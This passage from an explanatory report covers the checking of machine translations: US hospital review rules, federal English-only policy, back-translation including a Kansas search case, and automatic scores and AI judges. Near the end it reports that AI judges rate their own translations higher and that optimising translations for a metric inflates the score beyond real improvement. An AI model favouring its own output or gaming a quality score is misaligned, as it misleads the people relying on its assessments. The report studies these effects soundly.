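US hospitals are not free to follow the Spanish column. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes almost every hospital, clinic and insurer. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a detailed rule under it in 2024. The relevant text is section 92.201 of title 45, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, as published in the eCFR, a continuously updated but unofficial online edition of federal regulations. It requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

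Any one of these conditions triggers the duty, and discharge instructions will normally meet at least one. The duty is the same in every language, however well the system performs. It is stricter than the framework by Kokorelias and colleagues in Toronto, which classes routine discharge instructions as moderate risk and recommends a bilingual check only "if feasible". A US hospital that followed that framework could therefore break the rule.

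Being bilingual does not by itself qualify a nurse as a reviewer. Youdelman and de Kervor explain that a qualified translator must write both languages proficiently, translate accurately and impartially using the necessary specialist vocabulary, and follow professional ethics.

Under the same rule, language help must be "accurate and timely", so a hospital that takes a week to produce a perfect translation may also be in breach. In an emergency, the rule lets an unqualified adult interpret until a qualified interpreter arrives, but the clause on machine translation has no such exception. That clause also doesn't say how quickly the human review must happen or how thorough it must be. When HHS assesses a hospital's compliance, it must give substantial weight to the importance of the communication and consider how effective the hospital's written procedures are. A hospital therefore has a legal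 reason to write down how it decides which material needs human review.

The clause has remained in place through several changes to the surrounding law. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity. HHS (2026) confirmed in a June notice that the other provisions remain in force, and the online edition still contained the clause on 20 July 2026.

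Three days later, HHS announced that it would enforce Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, an older law against discrimination on the basis of race, colour or national origin, only where the discrimination was intentional. It had previously also acted against policies with discriminatory effects, whatever their purpose. The Department of Justice (2025) had made the same change to its regulations the previous December. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, a briefing for providers of services to older people, notes that the HHS change is limited to Title VI. The duty to have machine translations reviewed therefore remains, but a patient harmed by a hospital's English-only paperwork has lost one way to complain about it.

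HHS does not appear to have publicly enforced the machine translation clause, but it still acts on other communication failures. In September, HHS (2026) announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over the care of a deaf patient in its emergency department.

### Federal agencies and the English-language order

Federal agencies have been moving towards fewer translations and more use of machines. In March 2025, President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked a 2000 order that had required agencies to improve access for people with limited English. The new order does not require any agency to stop translating. The Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), the Attorney General's July memo on carrying out the order, encourages agencies to consider running some programmes only in English and making "responsible use"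 of AI and machine translation. It does not define responsible use or mention human review.

Under the memo, agencies should translate "mission critical" information accurately and add a note that the English version is authoritative. The note may protect the agency in a dispute, but it does little to help recipients who cannot read the English. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) contrasted the memo's support for AI with the government's own translation guide.

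The Justice Department has also withdrawn its 2002 guidance for organisations that receive federal money. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO 14224 "Designating English as the Official Language of the United States"*, organisations following that guidance considered how many people with limited English they dealt with and how often, how important the service was, and what they could afford. Counting speakers makes sense for deciding which templates to translate first, but it favours Spanish, where machine translation needs the least correction.

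Neither the order nor the memo changes hospitals' duties. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* points out that both are addressed to federal agencies.

### Rules in the UK, the EU and the courts

The English health service's 2018 guidance on interpreting and translation in primary care advised against automated online services such as Google Translate, because nothing assured their quality. This rule is simpler than the American one because it does not provide for a human to check and correct the output.

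EU Directive 2010/64 gives criminal suspects who do not understand the language of the proceedings a right to written translations of essential documents, including charges and judgments. The translations must be good enough to keep the proceedings fair, but the directive does not mention machine translation or specify who must check them.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, including some that authorities use to examine asylum claims. But a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage in the law, gives translating initial documents as an example of a preparatory task that can keep a system out of that category. Preparatory work can still decide a case. If a machine mistranslates a date in an asylum seeker's first statement, the correct date may later look like a contradiction.

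US immigration courts require a person to vouch for each translation. Anyone who files a foreign-language document must attach an English translation and a statement signed by the translator, certifying that they are competent in the language and that the translation is true and accurate to the best of their abilities. The translator could use a machine draft, but would have to know both languages to sign honestly.

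### Does compulsory review protect patients?

The case for compulsory review is strongest for languages such as Somali, where nearly every machine-translated document in Seattle contained a clinically significant error. Neither the nurse nor the family can reliably spot these errors, and a hospital under pressure to save money has little reason to look for them. Requiring review by law also gives hospitals a reason to keep translators available. Without that requirement, they might come to rely on machine translation in every language because it works well in Spanish.

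The argument against requiring human review is that a hospital without a reviewer may give the family nothing in its own language. Youdelman and de Kervor report that neither Medicare nor most private insurers pay for language services. Only 18 states reimburse providers for them under the main fee-for-service part of Medicaid and the related children's programme. The rule does not let a hospital use English whenever review is inconvenient, but weak enforcement could make English the safer choice for the hospital. A mistranslated sheet is evidence of a specific mistake, whereas a family that misunderstood an English sheet may never learn that it was entitled to anything else.

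The protection the rule gives therefore depends on what hospitals do when no reviewer is free. If they use approved templates and telephone interpreters, patients lose little by waiting for a checked text. If they hand out English instructions, the rule probably does more harm than good for Spanish speakers, at least with ordinary instructions. For Somali speakers, even an English sheet may be safer than the kind of machine translation that Martos and colleagues tested.

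HHS could reduce the conflict by allowing unreviewed translation in a language once a hospital had shown, on its own documents, that the system made serious errors no more often than professional translators did. Few hospitals could show this today. The Seattle study needed two professional translators per language to score the results, and its 34 documents were still too few to settle the question for Spanish.

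## Translating the output back

A deployer who cannot read an output can have it translated back into the source language (*back-translation*) and compare the result with the source. A faithful back-translation of the ward's Somali discharge sentence lets a nurse who reads only English spot all three errors: the missing driving ban, "keep" instead of "stop", and the invented "with food".

But the nurse now relies on two translations and can read only the second. If the back-translation is inaccurate, it can hide errors in the output or suggest errors that aren't there.

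### By people and by machines

Researchers who use the same questionnaire in several countries have relied on back-translation for decades. One translator puts the source into the other language, and a second, who has not seen the source, translates the result back. Someone compares the back-translation with the source and asks both translators about any differences to find out whose translation caused each one. They correct the translation and may repeat the process. People can also check signed video this way, by translating the signing back into speech or text.

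*Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (Brislin, 1970) made the method widely known. In it, 94 bilingual people in Guam, who spoke ten languages between them, translated or back-translated six essays. Quality varied with the language, the subject and the difficulty of the text. Brislin cautioned that a back-translation could match the original even if the translation was flawed. The two translators might share a habit of pairing words that are not quite equivalent, such as "friend" and "amigo", or the second might work out what a poor translation was meant to say. Brislin concluded that researchers could show a translation was equivalent by comparing how people responded to it and to the original.

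Back-translation became standard in some fields. Tyupa (2011), in *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Translation as a Quality Assessment Tool*, cites a survey of 47 nursing studies that had translated questionnaires or similar instruments. Of those studies, 38 used back-translation.

In the machine version, the user swaps the two languages in the app, and the same system translates its own output back. This is free and takes seconds, but it involves no independent second translator, and the user has nobody to ask if the back-translation differs from the original.

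### Three misleading results

A bad back-translation does not prove that the output is bad. *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) made the classic case against checking translations this way, using examples from free online translators of the time. One of them, Babelfish, translated "Select this link to look at our home page" into acceptable Italian, then translated the Italian back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page." Anyone judging the Italian by that back-translation would have rejected a usable translation.

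Back-translation can also remove an error. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) tested this with errors planted in translated farm machinery manuals. One English manual said that used oil "must be collected and disposed of", but the altered Estonian version had "should" instead. A language model trained on similar manuals translated the Estonian back as "must". Such a model tends to produce likely English, and instructions in these manuals usually say "must".

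A wrong translation can also come back perfectly. Babelfish translated "tit for tat" literally into "melharuco para o tat", which means nothing in Portuguese, and then back into "tit for tat". Back-translation can also hide distinctions that English does not make. Formal and informal forms of address both come back as "you", as the translation company cApStAn points out in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys*. A letter that addressed an elderly patient like a small child could therefore look fine in back-translation.

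Somers also tested whether these problems average out over longer texts. Five systems translated four texts of about 100 sentences each and then translated them back. On one measure of word overlap, the scores for the translations and the back-translations were almost uncorrelated (−0.04). On another, the correlation was 0.61, which Somers still considered too weak to be useful. But those older systems often resorted to translating word for word, which tends to restore the original wording, and matching words raise the score on both measures even when the sentence makes no sense.

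Evidence from current models is more favourable. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* ranks six versions of openly available models by their back-translation scores and by their ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94. The researchers also found that models instructed to translate faithfully tended to reproduce awkward phrasing instead of correcting it. However, the correlation covers only seven languages, all with plenty of text available, and is based on averages for whole models. Such scores can help a deployer choose a system, but they do not show whether a particular discharge sheet is right.

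### A roadside search in Kansas

On 21 September 2017, a Kansas state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, whose car had a suspended registration. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English and the trooper spoke no Spanish, so the trooper typed questions into Google Translate on a laptop and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen.

The trooper later testified that he had asked to search the car, pointing to his eyes and then to the car, and that Cruz-Zamora had agreed. The trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. Cruz-Zamora asked the court to exclude the drugs from evidence, saying he had not understood that the trooper was asking for permission.

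In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas considered a trooper's use of Google Translate to ask "Can I search the car?" The software produced "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which it translated back as "Can I find the car". One professional interpreter testified that the Spanish was literally correct but not the question the trooper had meant to ask. Another said a Spanish speaker would not ask it quite like that.

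The opinion mentions this back-translation only as evidence from the hearing. At the roadside, the trooper had judged the translations by whether the answers seemed "appropriate", although by one interpreter's count Cruz-Zamora said nine times that he did not understand. Translating the question back would have given the trooper a reason to rephrase it or call an interpreter. But he could not have known from the result whether the error was in the Spanish or in the new English, and the court relied on bilingual witnesses to explain the problem. It was also luck that the back-translation gave any warning, because "buscar" can mean "look for" or "search for", and another system might have returned the trooper's original question from the same flawed Spanish.

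The court ruled that the government had not proved consent, and it excluded the drugs. Nobody had recorded what the trooper typed or what Cruz-Zamora read, so the court could not tell which question he had answered with "Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes." A deployer who uses back-translation should therefore keep the source, the output and the back-translation together.

The government also argued that the trooper had reasonably trusted Google, since someone who speaks no Spanish cannot check a human interpreter either. The court accepted that an officer might reasonably use the software to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when more reliable options existed. A federal court in Texas had accepted a similar search the year before, but there the officer had first asked in English, and the driver had responded by opening the trunk.

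### What a matching back-translation is worth

Even when a back-translation matches the source, the output may be wrong. The probability of this depends on three numbers. The error rate, *e*, is the share of outputs that are wrong. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs whose errors show in the back-translation. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs whose back-translations look wrong. The probability that an output is wrong although its back-translation looks right is

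*e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)].

The top line is the share of all outputs that are wrong but look right. The bottom line is that share plus the share that are right and look right.

The table uses the error rates for machine-translated sections in the Seattle study. It assumes that back-translation reveals 80% of errors and raises a false alarm for 20% of correct sections.

| Language | Error rate | Sections that look right, per 1,000 | Wrong sections among them | Probability that a section that looks right is wrong |
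|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 758 | 14 | 2% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 554 | 82 | 15% |
| Chinese | 52% | 488 | 104 | 21% |
| Somali | 92% | 248 | 184 | 74% |

Back-translation detects the same share of errors in every row, but a match is much weaker evidence of a correct translation in Somali than in Spanish. A match is least reassuring in the languages where deployers most need a check. To bring the Somali figure down to 2%, back-translation would have to detect more than 99.8% of errors.

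A mismatch, however, is more informative in Somali than in Spanish. Of every 1,000 Somali sections, 752 would look wrong, and 736 of those would be wrong. In Spanish, 242 would look wrong, but only 56 of those would be. A hospital should therefore treat an odd Somali back-translation as a strong reason to hold the sheet, but it should not rely much on a matching one when deciding whether to release it.

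The assumed rates are close to those Oksanen measured with a small general-purpose language model. An automatic rule, standing in for a human reader, used the model's back-translations to detect 81% of the planted errors, but it also flagged 24% of the unaltered passages. It detected 97% of changed numbers but only 70% of words replaced with their opposites, such as "on" for "off". These results come from farm machinery manuals in 24 European languages, and a tired nurse might notice fewer errors than the rule did.

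*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) reports a test without planted errors. Researchers took 3,000 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, and translated them back. Software ranked them by how much of the original Pali wording was lost. The worst-ranked fifth contained 139 of about 207 major errors, or 67%. The other 2,400 translations contained about 68, an error rate of 2.8%, compared with about 7% overall. This is close to the table's result for Spanish.

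The researchers deliberately included many high-risk passages, so the percentages might differ in an ordinary sample. They also tried a simpler score, based mostly on how novel the source passage was. It caught 147 major errors, including 128 that back-translation also caught. Back-translation therefore found few errors in this sample that the simpler score missed.

No comparable figures for Somali appear to exist. Both rates would probably be worse, because a system that handles Somali poorly is more likely to garble a correct text when translating it back.

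### Improving the machine version

Using a different system for the back-translation should help, because it is less likely to share the tendencies that caused the original error. But it is only a partial safeguard, since different systems learn from much of the same text and all tend to produce plausible sentences. Aiken (2010) quotes an earlier study, from before neural translation, which found that back-translation was still an unreliable measure of quality when researchers used several systems.

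A chatbot should do the back-translation in a new conversation. If the English original is still in the conversation, the model can copy it instead of translating. Burkert and colleagues avoided this in their benchmark by sending each back-translation as a separate request with no context. They acknowledge that the scores still reflect the quality of both the translation and the back-translation.

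The instructions may matter too. Oksanen told the model to translate exactly what the text said, including every number, warning and condition, and not to correct or complete anything.

Oksanen's results suggest that training a back-translation system on an organisation's own documents can make the check worse. After training on the manufacturer's manuals, the model's back-translations revealed only 65% of planted errors, down from 81%. For errors that changed "must" to "should" or "may", the figure fell from 94% to 30%. Meanwhile, a standard automatic quality score rose from 80.0 to 84.9. That score rewards back-translations for resembling the English manual, so a model can improve its score by restoring the manual's original wording where the translation got it wrong.

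### Comparing answers instead of sentences

Differences between two long texts are easy to miss, and many are harmless changes of wording. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, tried to make the important ones easier to find by asking the same questions about both texts. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model lists the facts in the source, and a second program discards any that the source does not support.
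2. A language model writes questions that the source can answer, usually three or four per passage.
3. Google Translate translates the output back into English.
4. The language model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation.
5. Software measures how similar each pair of answers is and averages the results.

For the discharge sentence, one question might be "How long must the patient not drive?" The source gives 48 hours, and the back-translation gives no answer. Another might be "What should the patient do with the blue tablets on Friday?" The answer is "stop taking them" from the source and "keep taking them" from the back-translation. The invented "with food" is harder to catch because the questions come from the source, which does not mention food. It would show only if it appeared in the answer to another question.

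The method worked well on errors the researchers planted in translations about COVID-19. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers had an average similarity of 0.815 when the translation contained only a spelling mistake and 0.496 when its meaning had changed.

The gap was much smaller for real errors in biomedical translations. Similarity averaged 0.736 for translations without meaningful errors and 0.688 for those with critical errors. The best version of the score had a correlation of 0.265 with professional translators' judgments.

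Ki and colleagues also simulated a decision to accept or reject each translation. The best version of their method agreed with the professionals 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for a score that measured how similar the back-translation was to the source. That advantage is less impressive than it seems, because a cruder version that rejected a translation only when more than five pairs of answers differed reached 74.19%. Passages had three or four questions on average, so the cruder version must have accepted most translations, and much of its agreement with the professionals may reflect how many translations were acceptable.

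Ki and colleagues assume that a high-quality system is unlikely to hide errors when it translates the output back. If the source has "must", the translation wrongly has "should", and the back-translation restores "must", both sets of answers will contain "must" and no question can reveal the error. The real errors also came from German, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, so they do not show how the method would perform in Somali. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), Ki, Duh and Carpuat later tested whether such questions and answers help people who cannot read the translation.

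### Human back-translators and a voice app

A human back-translator can work without knowing anything about the source, a precaution the physician at Harborview took in the informal check of Somali. Someone who has seen the original may unknowingly restore meaning that the translation lost. A human can also report that a sentence is clumsy or makes no sense.

A person who can translate Somali into English could usually compare the Somali translation with the English original directly, which would avoid the errors of a second translation. Human back-translation makes more sense when the person judging the errors, such as a doctor, does not know the language. It also lets researchers hide from that person whether a human or a machine produced the Somali version.

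*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* used back-translation for both reasons. The researchers took 14 passages of doctors' speech from recorded appointments, averaging 78.5 words and including every "um" and "ah". In early 2026, a researcher read the passages aloud in English to Google Translate's voice mode, which translated them into six languages. Interpreters who had completed four-week medical courses translated the original recordings into the same languages. Professional translators who had not seen the originals then translated both sets back into English.

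Two researchers compared the results with the originals. A clinician judged whether the errors they found mattered medically, without knowing the language or whether the app or an interpreter had produced the translation.

| Language | Google Translate: clinically wrong passages out of 14 | Interpreter: clinically wrong passages out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
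| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| All six | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |

In one case, "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" came back as "If you don't have a headache every morning". A patient following the second version might skip the treatment on some mornings.

The gap between the app's and the interpreters' error rates is more reliable than either rate alone, because the back-translators could have added errors to both sets of translations. Still, one researcher reviewed the app's passages and the other reviewed the interpreters', so part of the gap could come from one being stricter. The numbers are also small, and each language's result for interpreters may depend heavily on one person. The Amharic interpreter's translations contained far more errors than the others', and the researchers list back-translation as one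 possible reason.

The same doubt applies to individual errors. In one passage, "cyst" came back as "swelling". The first translation may have used the wrong word, or it may have used a word that covers both meanings, and the back-translator chose the wrong one. Only someone who understood the translated recording could tell which had happened.

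## Automatic quality scores and AI judges

A deployer who uses back-translation still has to compare two texts and decide which differences matter. Scoring software makes the comparison itself and returns a number or a list of errors within seconds. Developers built most of these tools to compare translation systems, and the tools are much less reliable on a single text.

### How software scores a translation

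The oldest methods compare the output with a *reference translation*, a human translation of the same source. BLEU counts the short runs of words the two share, and chrF counts shared runs of characters, so both penalise correct translations that use different words. A hospital could not use either on a new discharge sheet, because if it had a human translation it would hand that out instead. It could use them to compare systems on old sheets that already have human translations.

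COMET metrics predict the rating a person would give a translation. Researchers build them by training a neural network to reproduce people's ratings of thousands of translations. COMET-22 uses the source, the output and a reference (a human translation to compare the output with), while CometKiwi uses only the source and the output. Predicting a translation's quality without a reference is called *quality estimation*.

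xCOMET also marks the words it classifies as wrong and grades the severity of each error. To train such a detector, developers need translations in which people have marked the individual errors, which takes longer than giving a rating.

A general-purpose language model can do a similar job from instructions alone. In 2023, Kocmi and Federmann introduced GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 with three worked examples to list a translation's errors by type and severity. The types, such as mistranslation, omission and addition, come from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for human annotators. Researchers call a language model used this way a judge.

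Each method needs something that is scarce in low-resource languages, such as reference translations or human ratings. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes Google's recent metrics, which were trained on ratings and marked errors collected for WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. WMT has only recently added languages such as Maasai and Bhojpuri to its competitions. A trained metric will still produce a score for a language that is missing from its ratings, but those ratings contain no evidence of what readers of that language consider an error. A prompted judge needs no ratings, but it does need competence in the language, and its training data usually includes as little of that language as the translation system's does.

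### Scoring the discharge sentence

Yamada (2026), in *Agentic AI Translate*, describes a prototype translator that turns a GEMBA-MQM error list into a score:

score = −25 × (critical errors) − 5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors).

The Somali version of the ward's discharge sentence contained three errors. A competent judge might score them like this:

| Error | Type | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
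| "Stop" became "keep" | Mistranslation | Critical | −25 |
| The driving ban is missing | Omission | Critical | −25 |
| "With food" is new | Addition | Minor | −1 |
| Total | | | −51 |

Yamada's prototype accepts a translation that scores −2 or better. It sends anything worse back to the translating model with the error list, for up to two revisions.

The severities are debatable. If the tablets only work on an empty stomach, adding "with food" is not a minor error. The formula is exact, but the score also depends on which errors the judge finds. A judge that flagged only "with food" would give the sentence −1, and the prototype would accept it.

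### Ranking systems and ranking sentences

WMT tests scoring tools against human raters every year. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report results for 16 language pairs, using passages chosen to be difficult. They measured how well each tool agreed with people about which of two translation systems was better overall and which of two translations of the same passage was better. A score of 1 means full agreement. The table gives averages for the 14 language pairs that had reference translations.

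| Tool | What it reads | Agreement on systems | Agreement on single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | Source and output | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 as judge | Source and output | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| chrF | Output and reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | Source, output and reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi | Source and output | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Control | Output only | 0.572 | 0.494 |

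The two language models were the best in this table at ranking systems, but on single passages neither beat a control program that never saw the source. Both results are possible because mistakes about individual passages partly cancel out over a whole test set. CometKiwi did not beat the control on either measure. The control cannot compare the output with the source, so a tool that does no better offers little evidence that the output is faithful to the source.

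The passage figures may make the judges look worse than they are, because many pairs of translations were probably close in quality, and people disagree about those too. Lavie and colleagues were surprised that chrF, a simple count of matching characters, did so well on single passages, and they have no firm explanation.

### Finding the worst translations

A deployer may only need software to catch terrible translations, not to rank decent ones. Lavie and colleagues tested how well tools caught translations that a human rater had scored below 10 out of 100. The next table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of bad translations a tool found with the share of its warnings that were right. A perfect tool would score 100%.

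| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% | 46% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% | 54% |
| CometKiwi | 84% | 58% | 55% | 41% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% | 44% |
| Control that reads only the source | 76% | 18% | 8% | 26% |

A control that never saw a translation still reached 76% on Arabic, which makes the other Arabic scores less impressive than they look. So many of the Arabic translations had failed that flagging nearly all of them was probably enough to score well. In Bhojpuri, spoken in northern India and Nepal, GPT-4.1 scored half as well as the second human. The researchers also chose the cut-off that gave each tool its best result in hindsight, which a deployer could not do.

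Many of these failures were outputs in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. Some recipients could still have read the text, so the test is better evidence about obvious failures than about dangerous ones.

Locating errors within a passage was even harder. A second person's markings matched the first's with an average F1 of 47%. The best software averaged 13%, as did the larger version of xCOMET. This measure is strict, because a tool loses points for marking a slightly different stretch of text. But xCOMET also missed most of what people had marked, and in English-to-Ukrainian translations it found only about 3%.

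Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, tests how well automatic tools detect hallucinated text. Annotators often marked an entire Maasai passage as wrong, frequently because the system had made it up. The two sets of human markings matched with an F1 of 93%, while xCOMET scored 17% and the best submission 35%. Averaging xCOMET's results passage by passage raises its score to 49%. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) warns that this method can inflate the scores of tools that miss many errors, so a deployer comparing published figures should check which method produced them.

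Better human ratings can improve automatic metrics. *SSA-COMET* (Li and Wang, 2025) collected more than 63,000 human judgments of translated news sentences in 13 African language pairs and trained new metrics on them. The new metrics clearly outperformed AfriCOMET, an earlier metric for African languages. They were also competitive with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest language model in the study, particularly in languages such as Twi, Luo and Yorùbá. They are therefore a better choice than a general metric for those languages, though results on news sentences are weak evidence of how well they would score translated discharge sheets.

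### Critical errors and stated confidence

Some researchers ask a language model directly whether a translation contains a critical error, instead of using a quality score. In *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) tried this on three English–German datasets and measured success with a correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With brief instructions and no examples, GPT-4o scored 0.95 on a dataset built largely from planted errors, 0.55 on WMT's 2022 data and 0.33 on its 2021 data, where the changes of meaning are subtler.

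Further training on about 170,000 labelled translations raised the smaller GPT-4o mini to 0.92 on the 2022 data but only 0.51 on the 2021 data. Newer models may do better, but a vendor's results on planted errors are poor evidence of how a tool handles real ones. Most low-resource languages also don't have 170,000 labelled translations to train on.

An AI judge's warnings can also seem more reliable than they are in a language the translating model handles poorly. In *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (Bao and Carpuat, 2026), GPT-5.2 looked for mistakes in the reasoning a small model wrote before translating. Bilingual annotators confirmed 93% of its warnings for Urdu but only 50% for Spanish. They also found major errors in 28 of the 30 Urdu translations and 5 of the 30 Spanish ones. The higher confirmation rate doesn't necessarily mean GPT-5.2 understood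 Urdu better than Spanish, because most warnings will be right when nearly everything is wrong, as with mismatched back-translations in Somali.

Asking a model how sure it is does not reliably reveal its translation errors. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) tested two older models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, on translations from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian. They asked each model how confident it was in the words of its own translations, without telling it that the translations were its own, and also recorded the probabilities it had calculated while translating. Neither method was good at identifying the words that people had marked as wrong. F1 scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.23, compared with 0.01 to 0.11 for random guessing.

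A model's internal probabilities mislead because a low probability may only mean that several good synonyms were available. The model's stated confidence avoids that problem but was no more accurate overall, and the two measures had little or no correlation.

### Errors in the reference translations

Reference-based scores assume that the human translation is good. In WMT's 2025 evaluation, human raters also scored the reference translations, which professional translators had produced from scratch. The references clearly ranked first in five language pairs, but ranked only 9th to 11th of 19 for English to Russian and 11th to 13th of 19 for English to Chinese.

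A poor reference translation lowers the score of any translation better than it. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs that had good references with pairs that had poor ones. For BLEU, chrF and similar metrics, agreement with human rankings of systems was about 0.15 lower where the references were poor. Several language-model judges that did not use references agreed with people more in the pairs with poor references, so those languages were probably not harder to score.

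A faulty reference translation could stay in a test set for years in a language that, unlike Russian or Chinese, has few translators who could spot it. A deployer that builds its own test set should have a second translator check the references before using them to choose a system.

### Averages hide rare errors

Suppose two systems each translate 1,000 sentences of instructions for patients. System A makes one minor error in every sentence, such as a clumsy word, and averages −1 under the MQM formula. System B translates 990 sentences perfectly and makes one critical error in each of the other ten, for an average of −0.25. System B gets the better score even though it gives ten patients dangerous instructions.

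*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) found this problem in a strategy game where AI players negotiated through machine translation. In 46 messages, the translation turned "disarmament" into its opposite, "armament". More of these reversals went with more failed moves and more conflicts between players, but the number of reversals had almost no correlation (0.08) with the average score from COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. The score did fall sharply (a correlation of −0.93) when translations contained stray phrases such as "here is the translation", which a reader would skip.

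The same researchers had models translate 360 short English texts, each about one person, and asked native speakers how many people the translation described. EuroLLM 22B had the highest COMET-QE score in Arabic (81.0), but readers of its translations counted correctly only 76.9% of the time. They counted correctly 87.2% of the time with Gemma 3 12B, which scored 79.0. Mohammed and colleagues cite news reports of asylum applications rejected after a similar error, in which a translation changed "I" to "we" and one person's claim appeared to cover several.

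A deployer can reduce this problem by asking for the number of critical errors and the worst-scoring passages as well as the average score, but this only helps with errors the tool can find.

### Shared blind spots

Translation systems and AI judges learn from much of the same text, and sometimes they are the same model. A judge may then miss an error for the same reason the translation system made it.

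Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built a test of such errors, the Last Translation Benchmark. Contributors submitted 3,456 texts and recordings that at least eight of ten leading systems had mistranslated. One is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a feminine Czech word for "nurses", although only men can hold that record. For each example, the contributor wrote a correct translation and one or more rules for what a translation must get right.

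On the 911 texts used for scoring, human translations followed the rules almost every time, GPT-5.6 Sol's about a third of the time, and Google Translate's less than 4% of the time. Judges without the rules still gave the machine translations high scores. Qwen 3.7 Plus gave GPT-5.6 Sol's translations an average of 89.7 out of 100 and the human ones 81.7. COMET-QE gave the human translations 60.3, the lowest score of any translator in the study, and Google Translate's 69.8, one of the highest.

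The pass rates show that output can score highly and still contain an error that a bilingual reader would recognise. They do not measure how often the systems fail on ordinary text, because these examples are deliberately hard.

When the researchers showed the rules to the translating models, the average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. It reached only 12.9% when the models first had to predict the pitfalls themselves. The models could mostly avoid errors they had been warned about but rarely predicted them on their own. System rankings based on the rules had a correlation of 0.91 with human rankings, compared with 0.35 for rankings from judges without rules and 0.16 for those from automatic metrics.

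A hospital could use this method for the discharge sentence. Staff could write the rules "the translation must forbid driving for 48 hours" and "the patient must stop the blue tablets on Friday", and have a judge check each one. Staff can write these rules without knowing Somali, but the judge must process Somali well enough to apply them. A qualified reader would have to supply any rules that depend on knowing the language, such as which of two Somali words to avoid because a patient would misunderstand it.

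Judging output with a different model from the one that produced it also helps. Zouhar and colleagues found that most judges ranked their own translations higher than other models did. The gap was 28% of the possible range for Gemma 4 and 15% for GPT-5.4 Mini, though Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked its own work lower than others did. Yamada, whose prototype uses one model family for both producing and judging output, calls this its weakest link and plans to add a judge from another family.

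A second judge helps to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. If each judge misses 30% of critical errors, 9% get past both when their misses are independent, and 30% when they miss the same errors. Judges from different companies will fall somewhere in between, and a deployer can find out where only by testing them on errors that qualified readers have identified.

### Optimising for the score

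Developers also use quality scores to build better systems. They may train only on highly rated translations, or have the system produce many candidates and release the one with the best score. The score is then no longer an independent check, a problem that *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls "metric interference".

One model produced 20 Chinese candidates for each English text, and COMET-22 was used to choose among them. The average COMET-22 score rose from 87.22 to 88.38, a gain that would normally mean people preferred the new version more than 90% of the time. CometKiwi and xCOMET scores also rose, but chrF fell from 43.23 to 39.75 and BLEU from 44.46 to 40.21.

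The drop in matching words does not prove that the translations got worse. Other studies have found that people tend to prefer translations chosen with a quality metric over a system's default output. But the score exaggerates the improvement, and Pombal and colleagues saw the same distortion when they compared COMET-22 with human ratings. It also affected language-model judges. When they used Prometheus 2 to choose among Chinese-to-English translations, the scores it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while scores on every specialised translation metric they reported got worse.

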